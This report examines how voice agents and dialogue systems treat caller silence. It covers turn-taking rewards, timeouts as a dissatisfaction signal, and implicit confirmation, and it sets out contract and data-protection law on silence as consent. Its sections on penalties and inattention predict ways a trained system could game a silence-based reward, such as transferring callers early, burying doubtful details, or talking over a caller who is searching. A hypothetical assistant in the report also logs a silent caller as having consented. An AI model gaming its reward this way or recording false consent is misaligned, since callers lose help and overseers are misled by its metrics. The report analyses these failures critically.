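- R(habits) runs from −1 to 0 and covers other mistakes. Missing a turn, speaking without cause and letting a backchannel run on each carry a penalty of 0.5.

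On Fisher telephone conversations kept out of training, the model's average error in when it started speaking fell from 0.98 to 0.69 seconds. The share of turns in which it stopped in good time rose from 92.1% to 98.7%. In a separate test with hesitant speakers, the delay before a reply fell from 7.33 to 0.24 seconds, and the share of replies that began over the user's voice fell from 8% to 5%. Scores for reasoning and factual knowledge rose slightly. Training another version to imitate the same kind of human conversations, without the reward, lengthened the delay to 14.24 seconds.

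These are large improvements, but the 5% figure excludes replies that begin during a user's pause. Such interruptions are the main danger for a caller who is still thinking, and a model that replies within a quarter of a second has many chances to interrupt.

The model also learns little about long silences from this training. Each window starts no more than a second before the human spoke, and the model's part lasts at most 200 frames (16 seconds), so the reward never covers a full 30-second search. Li and colleagues found that starting the windows earlier sharply lowered the average reward, so longer windows may not be enough. Recordings of human agents waiting while callers look for something would at least provide suitable examples.

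Reinforcement learning has had mixed effects on how readily speech models fill a silence. Peng and colleagues tested PersonaPlex and Moshi with and without this training. After 1.5 seconds of silence, the trained version of PersonaPlex spoke in 56% of trials, down from 83%, but the trained version of Moshi spoke in 18%, up from 12%.

### "My number is… hold on"

When an agent asks for an account number, the caller might say "my number is… hold on" and spend the next 30 seconds searching drawers for it.

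With OpenAI's silence-based detection at its default setting, half a second of quiet ends the caller's turn. The agent might reply in the pause after "my number is", or after "hold on" with "Sure, take your time." Suppose that second reply ends three seconds after "hold on", and the idle timeout is six seconds, as in Bakkum's sample code. If each check takes two seconds to say, the agent asks whether the caller is still there 9, 17 and 25 seconds after "hold on". OpenAI describes this detector as working on audio volume, so a loud bang from the drawers might pass for speech and prompt another reply. *People Making Conversation* confirms that such a detector triggers a reply after almost any short pause, but the repeated checks are a prediction from the settings.

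A meaning-based detector would have conflicting evidence about whether the caller had finished, because "My number is" is plainly incomplete but "hold on" is a complete sentence. If the detector treats the turn as finished, the agent replies at once. Otherwise the agent replies after at most eight seconds, which is still at least 22 seconds too early. It would then probably stay quiet until the caller spoke, because OpenAI's idle timer does not work in this mode. That silence would suit this caller, but a dead line would stay open unless the developer added a timer. The only test of this detector described here used pauses of about a second, so the prediction for "hold on" is untested.

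A full-duplex model could say "sure" and then keep quiet until it heard a digit, but the evidence for Moshi and PersonaPlex is discouraging. If they broke silence at the same rate over 30 seconds as in Peng and colleagues' ten-second tests, Moshi would stay quiet to the end in about a quarter of calls (0.63³) and PersonaPlex in almost none. Even when Xing and colleagues' users asked for silence, Moshi complied in only 7.5% of trials. GPT-Live may do better, since OpenAI says the developer version handles silence without interrupting the conversation, but none of the tests above measures this over 30 seconds.

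A human agent would hear the drawers and know that the caller was still looking. Peng and colleagues' results give little reason to expect current models to use such a clue, although their experiment varied words and pauses, not background noises. Researchers could easily test this directly by recording the caller once, playing the recording to each system after it asked for the number, and counting the interruptions before the caller came back. Repeating the test without the drawer noises would show whether the sounds made any difference.

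## Counting silence as dissatisfaction

Li and colleagues rewarded a speech model for matching the timing of human speakers. Researchers who train telephone systems have more often rewarded the result of the whole call, so they need some sign of whether the caller was satisfied. Callers don't always answer surveys, but every platform logs no-input events (called timeouts in most of the research), so a designer may be tempted to lower a call's reward for each one.

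The argument for counting silence as dissatisfaction is that callers give lower ratings to calls with more timeouts, that the silence in those calls either expresses or causes the callers' displeasure, and that a policy that produces fewer timeouts therefore serves callers better. There is some evidence that timeouts go with low ratings, but much less evidence that silence explains the low ratings or that removing the timeouts would help.

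### Distress features in train-timetable calls

Some of the earliest evidence comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (1999), in which Singh, Kearns and colleagues at AT&T Labs analysed 146 calls to TOOT, an experimental telephone service for train times. After each call, the user said whether they would use the system again, and the call earned a reward of 1 for yes, 0 for maybe and −1 for no.

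The researchers used the logs to estimate how often each action by the system led from one dialogue state to another. From these estimates, they calculated the value of each state, which is the average future reward if the system always takes the best available action. In one experiment, they described each state by how many of five facts about the journey, such as the departure city, the system had marked as obtained, and how many "distress features" had occurred so far. These features included timeouts, requests for help, and resets, in which the user asks to start over.

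States with more distress features had lower values. The researchers got much the same result when they based the reward on whether users thought they had completed the task.

The experiment pooled the distress features, so the effect of timeouts alone is unknown. Users who ask for help or a reset tell the system that something is wrong, but silent users don't. As a made-up example, suppose that calls with a reset or a help request have an average reward of −0.2 and all other calls have an average reward of 0.2, whether or not they contain a timeout. Higher pooled counts would still correlate with lower rewards, because calls with more distress features are more likely to include a reset or a help request.

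Call length may also explain part of the result. In a separate experiment on the same calls, Singh and colleagues found that longer calls had lower values, and users have more chances to be silent in a longer call.

### Timeouts as a predictor of satisfaction

PARADISE, a method for evaluating voice systems, can separate timeouts from other signs of trouble. Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed it in *PARADISE* (1997) to predict user satisfaction from measurements of a call. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review, describes it as a baseline still in wide use.

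An evaluator first has people carry out set tasks with the system and rate each call in a survey. The evaluator also measures how well each call achieved its task and what it cost the user, for example in time or repeated questions. Linear regression then finds the weights that best predict the ratings:

Performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

Here κ measures task success, corrected for chance agreement. Each cᵢ is a cost, and α and the wᵢ are the weights. N subtracts each measure's average and divides by its standard deviation, so the weights of seconds and error counts are comparable. The evaluator drops any measure that does not significantly improve the prediction and fits the equation again. Once the weights are known, the equation can score new calls without a survey, so it can serve as a reward.

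Walker, in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (2000), used it this way for ELVIS, a system that read people their email over the telephone. In the training calls, 73 people each completed three sets of tasks, for a total of 219 calls. The survey produced a satisfaction score between 8 and 40. Walker offered the regression many measures, including the number of timeouts and their share of all utterances, and it retained four:

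Performance = 0.27·(task completion) + 0.54·(recognition score) − 0.09·(interruptions) + 0.15·(rejections)

Neither measure of timeouts was among them. The equation accounted for 39% of the variation in satisfaction, so most of it came from something else.

The positive weight on rejections is surprising. A rejection occurs when the system says it did not understand, so a designer setting the weights by intuition would probably have made this one negative. One possible explanation is that the recognition score already reflects rejections. Between two calls with the same score, callers may prefer the one in which the system said it did not understand to the one in which it acted on a misunderstanding.

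Litman and Pan found a similar result for timeouts with TOOT in *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*. They had 20 people make four calls each and tested timeouts as a separate predictor of satisfaction. The regression retained recognition, task success and elapsed time, but not timeouts, and those three measures together explained 55% of the variation in satisfaction. This suggests that timeouts may have contributed little to the pooled result from the same system, although the two sets of calls were not identical.

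A regression can drop a measure that is related to satisfaction if the remaining measures carry the same information. Walker and colleagues illustrated their method with invented data for 16 users, in which the total number of utterances correlated at 0.91 with the number spent repairing errors. The regression kept the repair count and dropped the total, even though longer calls clearly had lower ratings. Timeouts may similarly accompany poor recognition and unfinished tasks. If so, adding a penalty for silence to a reward that already covers recognition and task completion would count the same problems twice.

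The relationship between call measurements and users' opinions is often weak. Möller's *Parameters for Quantifying the Interaction with Spoken Dialogue Telephone Services* lists the number of time-out prompts among the measures evaluators can take from a log. In a test with 24 users of a voice system for household devices, the highest correlation between any measure and any of the users' judgements was about 0.6. Even the length of a call correlated very little with how long it seemed to the user. Möller gives no separate correlation for timeouts.

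### Silence and displeasure with a common cause

In the ELVIS calls, the dialogue style with more timeouts did also get lower ratings. In the "system-initiative" style, ELVIS told callers what they could say, for example "Say Read, Summarize, or say Help for more options." In the "mixed-initiative" style, it said "I've got your mail" and left the next step to the caller. If the caller was silent for too long, ELVIS listed the options.

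The table gives averages per call. ELVIS learned the policy in the last column from the training calls, and Walker then tested it on new callers.

| Measure | System-initiative | Mixed-initiative | All training calls | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeouts | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Timeouts as a share of utterances | 11% | 19% | 13% | 11% |
| Recognition score | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
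| Task completion, as reported by callers | 87% | 80% | 85% | 94% |
| Length in seconds | 339 | 296 | 312 | 369 |
| Satisfaction (8 to 40) | 28.9 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 31.7 |

Mixed-initiative calls had more timeouts and lower satisfaction, but they also had much worse recognition. The opening line could explain all three. A caller who doesn't know which commands the system accepts may say nothing, or may say something the recogniser can't handle. Either way, the caller will probably be less satisfied. A longer timer would have prevented some timeouts but left these callers just as unsure what to say.

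A caller can express displeasure by refusing to answer, but the system logs the same timeout when a patient caller is thinking or looking for something.

Silence could also cause displeasure, either because it takes time or because of what the system does next. Most systems reprompt the caller after every timeout, so it is hard to separate the effects of the silence and the reprompt using logs. A caller who loses their place in a list of digits because the system spoke has reason to be annoyed with the reprompt rather than the silence.

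Sometimes a reprompt helps the caller answer. In one of Walker's sample dialogues, ELVIS asks "Which sender?" and the caller says nothing. ELVIS then lists the four people who have sent messages and asks again, and the caller answers "Kim". If every timeout were counted as a fault, this one would be too, although the caller got the information they needed because the timer expired.

### Higher satisfaction without fewer timeouts

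A policy with fewer timeouts would not necessarily be better, even if silence correlated with dissatisfaction in every set of calls. Testing whether it is better requires changing the policy and asking callers what they think of the new one.

Walker did this with six people who had never used ELVIS. The learned policy used the system-initiative style, read out the first matching message straight away and adapted its summaries to the folder the caller was in. Satisfaction rose from 27.5 in the training calls to 31.7. Timeouts also rose, from 3.0 to 3.3 per call, but fell as a share of utterances because the calls were longer.

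Help requests also rose, from 0.66 to 1.11 per call, while cancellations fell from 0.26 to zero. A combined count of timeouts, help requests and cancellations, similar to the distress count for TOOT, would have risen from about 3.9 to 4.4. A designer who judged the two versions by that count would have rejected the one callers preferred.

The test had only 18 calls, and the improvement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). The choice of measure also matters, because penalising the share of utterances that were timeouts would have favoured the learned policy. Still, callers can evidently be more satisfied with a system that leaves them silent slightly more often.

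Litman and Pan's experiment provides similar evidence. Half of their participants used a version of TOOT that let them change how it ran the conversation by saying "change strategy". Task success was 80% with this version and 55% without it, and average satisfaction was 31.6 compared with 26.7. Timeouts did not differ significantly, so the benefit apparently did not come from a large reduction in silence. With only 40 calls in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

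### Interaction Quality as a reward

PARADISE needs a survey to set its weights, and its original form scores task success by comparing the outcome with a known goal. Real callers seldom state their goals in a form the software can check. In *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction*, Schmitt, Schatz and Minker (2011) proposed Interaction Quality, a score based on ratings from outside listeners instead of callers.

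Three advanced students of computer science and engineering rated 200 recorded calls to a bus information line in Pittsburgh. They scored each of the 4,885 exchanges (a system turn and the caller's response) from 5 (very good) to 1 (very poor). Every call started at 5. In 21% of exchanges, all three raters gave different scores, and the researchers used the median as the final label. They then trained software to predict the label from the system's log.

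The log measures included whether the latest response was a success, a rejection or a timeout. They also included the number and percentage of timeout prompts so far, the number in the last three turns, and whether the system was repeating its question.

Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, used the predicted score to train a dialogue policy. The estimator, a neural network that processes the sequence of turns in both directions, took "no input" as one possible status for each turn and also received an indicator for repeated questions. The reward for a call was

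R = −T + 5(iq − 1)

where T is the number of turns and iq is the estimated quality at the end, from 1 to 5. Each extra turn costs one point, and each step of quality is worth five. A good quality score can therefore add up to 20 points, the same amount that a more traditional reward gives for completing the task.

In an invented example, a call to a bus information line ends after eight turns with an estimated quality of 5, so its reward is −8 + 5 × 4 = 12. If the caller goes quiet twice while crossing the road to read the name of a stop, each silence leads to a reprompt. The call then takes ten turns, and the estimator lowers the quality to 4. The reward falls to −10 + 5 × 3 = 5, although the caller gets the same bus time. Of the seven lost points, two come from the extra turns and five from the lower quality score.

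If the timer were long enough to cover both searches, the log would contain eight turns, with no timeouts or repeated questions. The caller would be silent for just as long, but the reward would probably be 12 again because it counts turns rather than seconds.

The estimator learned how to interpret silence from raters, who had to guess what the caller felt. Schmitt and colleagues used raters because they considered it nearly impossible to track real callers' satisfaction during real tasks, and because callers' own ratings vary widely. Raters can hear the whole call up to that point, so their guesses are better informed than a count of silences. But if they treat silence as a sign of trouble, the estimator will learn to do the same, and so will the policy. *Analysis of Temporal Features for Interaction Quality Estimation* (Ultes, Schmitt and Minker, 2016) reports a correlation of 0.66 between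 Interaction Quality and user satisfaction. The two are clearly related, but that figure covers quality as a whole and does not show whether the raters interpreted silences correctly.

The estimator also makes errors. Averaged over the five possible scores, it chose the right one 54% of the time, and 94% of its estimates were within one step. A one-step error changes the reward by five points, as much as five extra turns. Ultes considers this effect small, but a consistent error about silent callers could easily outweigh the penalty for a reprompt.

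In simulated conversations about restaurants, hotels and laptops, the quality reward worked well. At the highest level of recognition errors, the system trained with it completed 82% of tasks, compared with 83% for one trained with a reward based on task success. The average conversation was also shorter, at 7.66 turns rather than 8.20, and estimated quality rose from 2.78 to 2.97. That rise was to be expected, because the same estimator supplied both the reward and the quality figure. The simulated difficulty was misunderstood speech, so the results are weak evidence about callers who are silent because they are looking for a bill. Ultes cites an earlier study that tested the general approach with real users.

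Timeouts could still influence the estimator even if they were left out of its inputs. Rojas-Barahona (2021), in *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, predicted the same quality scores from the words of the conversation alone. A reprompt appears in the transcript as a repeated question, so the estimator could learn to mark it down. With the predicted scores as the reward, a simulated bus service completed 97% of its more complex tasks, compared with 81% for a reward based on task success. In a preliminary test on restaurant conversations, the figures were 44% and 99%. Walker and colleagues warned in 1997 against assuming that an equation fitted to one task would suit another, and a silence penalty that works for bus enquiries may fail for billing calls.

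### How a penalty can favour the worse policy

Suppose a company compares two policies for its telephone service. Policy A asks for the caller's account number and deals with the problem itself. It solves 80% of calls, but half of all callers go silent once while they look for the number. Policy B transfers callers to a person early on. Only 10% of callers go silent, but many give up in the queue, and 55% of calls end with the problem solved. (All these numbers are invented.)

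If a solved call earns 1 and each silence costs c, the average rewards are

A: 0.80 − 0.50c

B: 0.55 − 0.10c

With no penalty, A is better by 0.25. The two are equal when 0.25 = 0.40c, or c = 0.625. Above that value, the system learns to prefer B.

| Penalty per silence | Policy A | Policy B | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.55 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 | A |
| 0.625 | 0.4875 | 0.4875 | Neither |
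| 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | B |

Among 1,000 callers, switching from policy A to policy B avoids 400 silences but leaves 250 more problems unsolved. If the penalty for each silence is above 0.625, B scores higher than A. Yet most callers who go silent under A are looking for a number that the system needs to help them. B's higher score might be justified if they were instead lost and close to hanging up.

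A much smaller penalty can have the same effect if a caller triggers several timeouts while looking for one number. With a seven-second timer and a question that takes three seconds to repeat, a caller who needs 30 seconds to find the number produces three no-input events. If every silent caller under policy A does this, and every silent caller under policy B produces one event before the transfer, A averages 1.5 events per call and B 0.1. B then scores higher once the penalty exceeds 0.25 / 1.4, or about 0.18. The short timer makes the better policy look worse even though the callers' behaviour and the results of their calls are unchanged.

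Each silence in the invented bus call lowered the score by 3.5 points, or 0.175 of the 20 points available for quality. That is well below 0.625 but almost exactly at the lower threshold. A designer could therefore reverse the choice between the two policies without setting an explicit penalty for silence.

### Ways to avoid the penalty

A policy trained with such a penalty learns whatever reduces the count most cheaply, and several ways of doing so leave callers worse off or no better off:

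- **Avoiding questions that need looking up.** The system could stop asking for account numbers, reference numbers and meter readings. Callers would be silent less often, but the system would be unable to do anything that depends on those details.
- **Filling the silence with talk.** To delay the no-input timer, the system could follow "Please read out your account number" with 20 seconds of advice about the company's website. Callers who are searching might find the number in time, while those who are thinking would have to do so over the advice.
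- **Transferring early.** A caller who has left the automated system can't produce another no-input event in its log. The quality reward could encourage this too, because every call starts with a score of 5. If a transfer after three turns left that score unchanged, the call would earn −3 + 20 = 17, compared with 12 for the bus call that took eight turns and gave the caller an answer.
- **Lengthening the timer.** With a 60-second timeout, nearly all no-input events disappear, so the log will show an improvement even if confused callers wait a full minute for help.
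- **Making the detector more sensitive.** If the system can change its speech detection threshold, it can let background voices stop the timer, and the silence never reaches the log.

These are predictions, because neither Walker nor Ultes trained a system with a direct penalty for each silence. Walker's system could choose who led the conversation, how to summarise messages and how to read them, but its responses to timeouts were fixed, so it also had few ways to exploit such a penalty. An agent built on a language model may write its own prompts and decide when to transfer a call, so a poorly chosen penalty could affect much more of its behaviour.

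Some of these changes can also help callers. A system that already knows the caller's telephone number may not need to ask for an account number, and a longer timer is often right for a question whose answer the caller has to look up. But the count falls by the same amount whether or not the change helped the caller.

### Silence as one alarm among several

Silence is easier to justify as an alarm during the call. An alarm is useful if it goes off more often in bad calls than in good ones and responding to it does little harm, even if it doesn't identify the cause of the trouble. Schmitt and colleagues suggested using quality predictions to change the dialogue strategy, pass a struggling caller to a human operator, or find badly designed prompts. Thirty timeouts a day at one question would be a good reason to listen to some recordings, even if half of those callers were silent because they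 were looking for a letter.

Combining silence with other signs makes the alarm more reliable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of calls are in trouble, and that a timeout occurs in 60% of those and in 30% of the rest. Among 1,000 calls, 60 troubled calls and 270 others contain a timeout, so a call with a timeout has only an 18% chance of being in trouble. Now suppose that callers ask for help in 30% of troubled calls and 3% of the others. A help request is stronger evidence than a timeout, and on its own raises the chance of trouble to 53%. The two together raise it to 69%, if they occur independently within each group.

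The history of a call is also more informative than its latest turn. Ultes and colleagues compared how well different groups of measures predicted Interaction Quality, where guessing would score about 20%. Measures from the current exchange alone scored 32.8%. All the measures together scored 49.5%, and removing those from the current exchange lowered this only to 49.4%. Extending the recent history from three exchanges to nine raised the score to 54.9%. A timeout on its own is therefore a weak reason to raise an alarm, but it becomes a much better one after several rejections and a repeated question.

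This supports pooling, as Singh and colleagues did with their distress features, when the aim is to find calls that need attention. If the system wrongly flags a call, it can ask "Would you like some help?" and the caller can decline. If the same mistake enters a reward, the caller cannot correct it, and training repeats it over thousands of calls.

A measure used as an alarm can also become a target if managers begin to judge a service by how rarely the alarm goes off. Call-centre software already reports a figure that could be used this way. Google Cloud's *Silence analysis*, a documentation page updated in August 2026, describes a feature that detects silences of more than five seconds in calls between customers and human agents and reports them as a percentage of the conversation. If neither side speaks for 40 seconds of a 200-second call while the customer looks for a bill, the figure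 is 20%.

Google Cloud presents the percentage of silence in a call as a measurement, not as a dissatisfaction score. There is little public evidence of how call centres use it. A manager could use it to find calls in which a slow computer kept customers waiting. But if the manager marked agents down for a high percentage, an agent could improve their score by chatting to customers who were trying to read out a number.

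## Counting silence as agreement

A system can also make the opposite assumption, that a silent caller agrees. Suppose someone calls a heating company about a broken boiler. The assistant suggests a visit on Friday and mentions a £60 call-out fee. The caller says nothing, and the assistant says, "I'll book Friday, then."

The assistant treats the caller's silence as agreement and books the engineer. It may also record the silence as consent, with an entry such as "customer agreed to Friday and to the fee". When the company later trains the assistant on past calls, it may score this one as a success because the caller did not complain.

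The booking may do no harm, since the caller can change it. The record of agreement is false if the caller never heard the offer, and the company may rely on it in a dispute. The score affects other callers, because training on it makes the assistant more likely to treat silence as agreement in later calls.

### Asking, or stating and moving on

In an implicit confirmation, such as "I'll book Friday, then," the system states what it has understood and goes on unless the caller objects. For an explicit confirmation, the system asks a question, such as "Did you say Friday?", and waits for the answer.

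Implicit confirmation saves a turn, but *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 2001) explains that it confuses people when the detail is wrong. In one recording, a caller to a Dutch train timetable service asked to go from Eindhoven to Reuver. The system replied, "On what day do you want to travel from Eindhoven to Winsum?" The caller had to answer the question and also reject the wrong station in it. Over the next few turns, the system changed Winsum to Utrecht and then to Zutphen, and finally asked for both stations again.

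In *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces*, Bohus (2007) counted how often people objected in 449 sessions with RoomLine, a telephone system for reserving conference rooms at Carnegie Mellon University. The table covers only the cases in which RoomLine had a detail wrong.

| How RoomLine mentioned the wrong detail | Cases | Caller corrected it at once |
|---|---|---|
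| Explicit confirmation ("Did you say 10 a.m.?") | 279 | 250 (90%) |
| Implicit confirmation ("starting at 2 p.m. ... until what time?") | 229 | 111 (48%) |
| In passing ("I found 3 rooms Monday between 2 and 4 p.m.") | 457 | 138 (30%) |

Callers left more than half of the wrong implicit confirmations uncorrected. They usually answered the next question without mentioning the mistake, so most of them did not trigger a no-input event.

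The callers also seem to have chosen which mistakes to correct. Of the 118 errors they let pass at first, they corrected 49 later in the call, and 47 of those affected whether they could complete the task. They never corrected another 14 that affected the task. The remaining errors mostly made no difference. In one case, the system wrongly registered a request for a whiteboard but still found a suitable room. For these callers, not objecting often meant that the detail was unimportant, whether or not it was right.

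After an implicit confirmation, RoomLine generally raised its confidence in the detail to 0.95 unless it detected a "no" or a new value. Bohus's counts suggest that this was too high. Callers did not try to correct 552 of the 554 right details or 118 of the 229 wrong ones, so a detail they did not try to correct was right in 552 of 670 cases, or 82%. Since 71% of all the details were right, the lack of an attempted correction was only fairly weak evidence that a detail was right.

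Complete silence may even be a sign that the system has made a mistake. Krahmer and colleagues found only nine silent turns in 443 exchanges. Callers were silent after three of the 87 implicit confirmations without an error and three of the 29 with one. Half of these six silences followed an error, although only a quarter of the confirmations contained one. Six silences are far too few to establish a rate. In one example, a caller asked to travel on the first day of Christmas, and the system said, "What time do you want to travel on July 12?" The caller said nothing. The system apologised for not understanding and asked about July 12 again. Krahmer and colleagues suggest that it should have switched to asking the caller explicitly to confirm the date.

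In the Dutch recordings, 92% of replies to a wrong implicit confirmation contained a correction, while the figure for RoomLine was 48%. The two figures are not comparable because Krahmer and colleagues excluded 44 exchanges, including those in which the caller accepted an error.

### What shows that someone has understood

People in conversation do not normally rely on the absence of an objection. According to Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, adding something to a conversation takes two people. The speaker presents an utterance, and the listener accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. They continue until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand, a process called grounding. Clark and Schaefer list five kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest:

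1. continued attention, in which the listener keeps looking and listening as before;
2. starting the next relevant contribution, for example by answering the question;
3. an acknowledgement, such as a nod or "uh huh";
4. a demonstration, such as a paraphrase;
5. a display, in which the listener repeats the words exactly.

The evidence people expect depends on what is at stake. In one of Clark and Schaefer's recordings, one speaker gives a book's identification number as "F six two". The other repeats it, the first says "yes", and the other says thanks. They also note that directory enquiries callers and operators set a high standard of evidence for names and numbers.

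A silent caller does not give even the weakest evidence on this list. Listeners show continued attention through eye contact and manner, and neither is available on the telephone. The RoomLine callers who answered the next question gave the second kind of evidence. Answering "until what time?" shows that the caller understood that question, but only suggests that they checked the starting time mentioned just before it.

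Clark and Schaefer criticise theories of conversation that treat a statement as shared knowledge unless there is evidence of a problem. Implicit confirmation relies on the same assumption. A system can still use implicit confirmation, but then it goes without the positive evidence that people look for.

The account is limited here because it concerns understanding rather than agreement. A caller who understands "I'll book Friday, then" may still want Thursday. An "uh huh" can be as ambiguous as silence, since it may mean only that the caller is following.

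### Conditions for taking silence as yes

Silence sometimes expresses agreement. If the chair of a meeting says "We'll finish at four unless anyone objects" and nobody speaks, the chair can reasonably finish at four. The people present heard and understood the proposal, knew how the chair would take their silence, had time to object, and could have done so without much trouble.

Suppose the heating company's caller had put the phone down to look for a bank card just before the assistant suggested Friday. The search takes 40 seconds, but the assistant waits only seven before booking.

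1. *Did the caller hear the proposal?* No, because they were in another room. The log would still show that the prompt played to the end.
2. *Did they understand it?* They couldn't have understood what they did not hear. If they had come back halfway through, they might have caught "£60" and missed what it was for.
3. *Did they know that silence would mean yes?* The assistant never said so. If it had explained the rule while they were away, they would have missed that too.
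4. *Did they have time to object?* Seven seconds might be enough for someone holding the phone, but not for someone with a drawer to search.
5. *Could they object at little cost?* They would have had to abandon the search and run back. Once the assistant has made the booking, they may have to call again, wait in a queue and perhaps pay a cancellation fee.

The company could do more to meet the last three conditions by explaining the rule at the start, waiting longer and making cancellation free. It can't show that the first two are met without some response from the caller, and if the system can get a response, it can usually ask the caller to say yes.

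Treating silence as agreement is most justified when the caller has just been speaking and has set the rule themselves, for example by saying "Read me the list and I'll stop you if anything's wrong." Even then, a block may prevent a caller who stammers from objecting in time.

### Silence in contract law

Contract law generally does not treat silence as acceptance. A digest by UNCITRAL (2004), the United Nations commission on trade law, quotes the UN convention on international sales of goods, under which silence or inactivity "does not in itself amount to acceptance". Under the convention, an oral offer must also be accepted immediately unless the circumstances indicate otherwise, so silence on a telephone call would normally let the offer lapse. The convention would not cover a household's boiler repair, but the principle is widespread.

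A person making an offer usually cannot make silence count as agreement by saying so in advance. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute that drafts model rules for commercial contracts, gives an example in *Formation and Authority of Agents*. A wine supplier offers to renew a contract and writes that it will assume the buyer agrees if it hears nothing by the end of November. The buyer dislikes the terms and does not reply. No new contract is formed, because a person who receives an offer is free to ignore it.

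Silence can count as acceptance when the parties' past dealings have made it so. In UNIDROIT's next example, a supplier has regularly delivered wine without confirming the buyer's orders. When the buyer places a large order for New Year, the supplier neither replies nor delivers. Because of its earlier practice, the supplier has accepted the order and broken the contract.

American common law also has exceptions. Davis (2017), in *Contracts in United States Common Law*, reproduces the relevant section of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the law. It allows silence to count as acceptance in three cases:

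- a person takes the benefit of services, with a reasonable opportunity to reject them and reason to know that the provider expects payment;
- the person making the offer has indicated that silence will do, and the other person stays silent intending to accept;
- earlier dealings make it reasonable to expect the person to speak up if they do not want to accept.

In the second case, the heating company would need to show what the caller intended as well as what the assistant announced. Williston explains why intent is hard to show in *Silent Inaction With Intent To Accept*, part of a treatise on American contract law. Silence "may be due to a variety of causes", and it remains ambiguous even when the person making the offer has said it will count as assent.

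Trans-Lex, an online collection of commercial-law principles, applies the maxim *qui tacet consentire videtur* ("whoever is silent seems to consent") mainly where a long business relationship, an established practice or a trade custom requires a person to reject an offer they don't want. A restaurant that reorders fish every morning from the same automated line might have such a practice, but someone calling about a boiler for the first time does not.

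### Consent to the use of data, and to a charge

European data-protection law is stricter. A recital to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, states that "silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity should not therefore constitute consent". Recitals explain a law and are not binding on their own, but the EU's Court of Justice has applied the same rule.

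In a case about website cookies, the court considered a box that the website had ticked in advance. The judges reasoned that a user might not have read the accompanying information or even noticed the box, according to the law firm Orrick (2019). Similarly, a caller in another room may not have heard the assistant's question. Debrecen Sun's *A contract for the provision of telecommunications services* (2020) describes a later case from Bucharest. The contract stated that the customer had agreed to the company's storing a copy of their identity document, but the company had ticked the box itself before the customer signed. An assistant that logs "customer consented" after a silence also fills in the customer's answer.

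Consent is only one of the legal grounds for using personal data, and the heating company doesn't necessarily need it to pass an address to an engineer. But if the company relies on consent to keep recordings for training its assistant, it can't count silence, or carrying on with the call, as agreement. A caller who answers "Morning or afternoon?" has not, by answering, agreed to that use of the recording. A spoken yes can be valid if the caller knows what it covers.

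Telephone-sales rules also limit what an automated seller can infer from silence. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's Telemarketing Sales Rule forbids telemarketers to charge customers without their express informed consent. If a free trial will turn into a paid subscription and the seller already holds the customer's account details, the customer must also give at least the last four digits of the account number and expressly agree to the charge, and the seller must record the whole transaction. Silence after "I'll put that on your card, then" would not satisfy the rule.

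In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under US robocall law. A company therefore generally needs a person's consent before using one in a sales call to them, so their silence during the call can't count as that consent.

### How inattention raises the score

A system that learns from calls may count silent callers as satisfied, even if nobody claims they consented. This happens if the developer labels every confirmation as correct unless the caller objects.

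Suppose that a system makes 1,000 implicit confirmations and gets 100 of them wrong, and, for simplicity, that callers object only to wrong ones. If 60% of the callers who hear a wrong detail object, the system logs 60 objections and records the other 940 confirmations, or 94%, as accepted. If more callers are driving or watching television and only 30% object, the recorded acceptance rate rises to 97%, although the system is still right only 90% of the time.

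In general, if e is the share of confirmations that are wrong and d is the share of those that draw an objection, then

apparent acceptance = 1 − e·d

while the true accuracy is 1 − e. The score rises when the system makes fewer mistakes, and also when callers catch fewer of them.

| Wrong, out of 1,000 | Callers who object to a wrong detail | Apparent acceptance | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
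| 100 | 60% | 94% | 90% |
| 100 | 30% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 60% | 97% | 95% |

The last two rows have the same number of objections. A manager who sees the figure rise from 94% to 97% can't tell from the log whether the system has halved its errors or callers have stopped listening. It would help to check a sample of recordings and count the customers who later call to change a booking.

Counting silence as agreement can make a careless policy look good. A system that can choose its own wording may learn to make callers less likely to object, for example by speaking faster, placing the doubtful detail in the middle of a long sentence, or following it immediately with another question.

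The RoomLine figures suggest how much the wording of a confirmation could affect the reward. If 100 details in every 1,000 were wrong and callers objected at the rates Bohus found, apparent acceptance would be 91% for explicit confirmation, 95% for implicit confirmation and 97% for a mention in passing. The wording that caught the fewest mistakes would earn the highest reward. This comparison is rough, because RoomLine did not assign the same details to each wording at random and some mistakes mattered more to callers than others. But the differences are large, and even a small one would be enough for a learning system to favor the wording with the higher reward.

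Labels can also treat accepted errors as correct in less obvious ways. Krahmer and colleagues trained software to detect errors from callers' replies, but they labelled an exchange as error-free if the caller explicitly accepted an error. The software was right 97% of the time by that standard. This labelling makes sense for predicting whether a conversation is running into trouble, but it would be misleading for predicting whether the caller ends up on the right train.

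Bohus and Rudnicky (2007), in *Implicitly-supervised learning in spoken language interfaces*, used a more cautious rule. They wanted a system to learn, without hand-labelled data, how confident it should be that it had understood a caller. The system took labels only from explicit confirmations, where a recognised "yes" marked the caller's previous turn as understood and a recognised "no" marked it as misunderstood. Any other reply produced no label, so silence never counted as a yes.

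They tested the rule on calls to RoomLine and to Let's Go! Public, a bus information service in Pittsburgh. The bus system explicitly asked callers to confirm everything it heard, and the rule labelled 33% of their turns. The labels agreed with human annotators 82.5% of the time, so even a spoken yes or no is far from perfect evidence after speech recognition. The resulting model still achieved 75% of the improvement that full hand-labelling gave over a simple baseline. RoomLine asked for explicit confirmation less often, so the rule labelled only 11% of turns and the model achieved 48% of the improvement.

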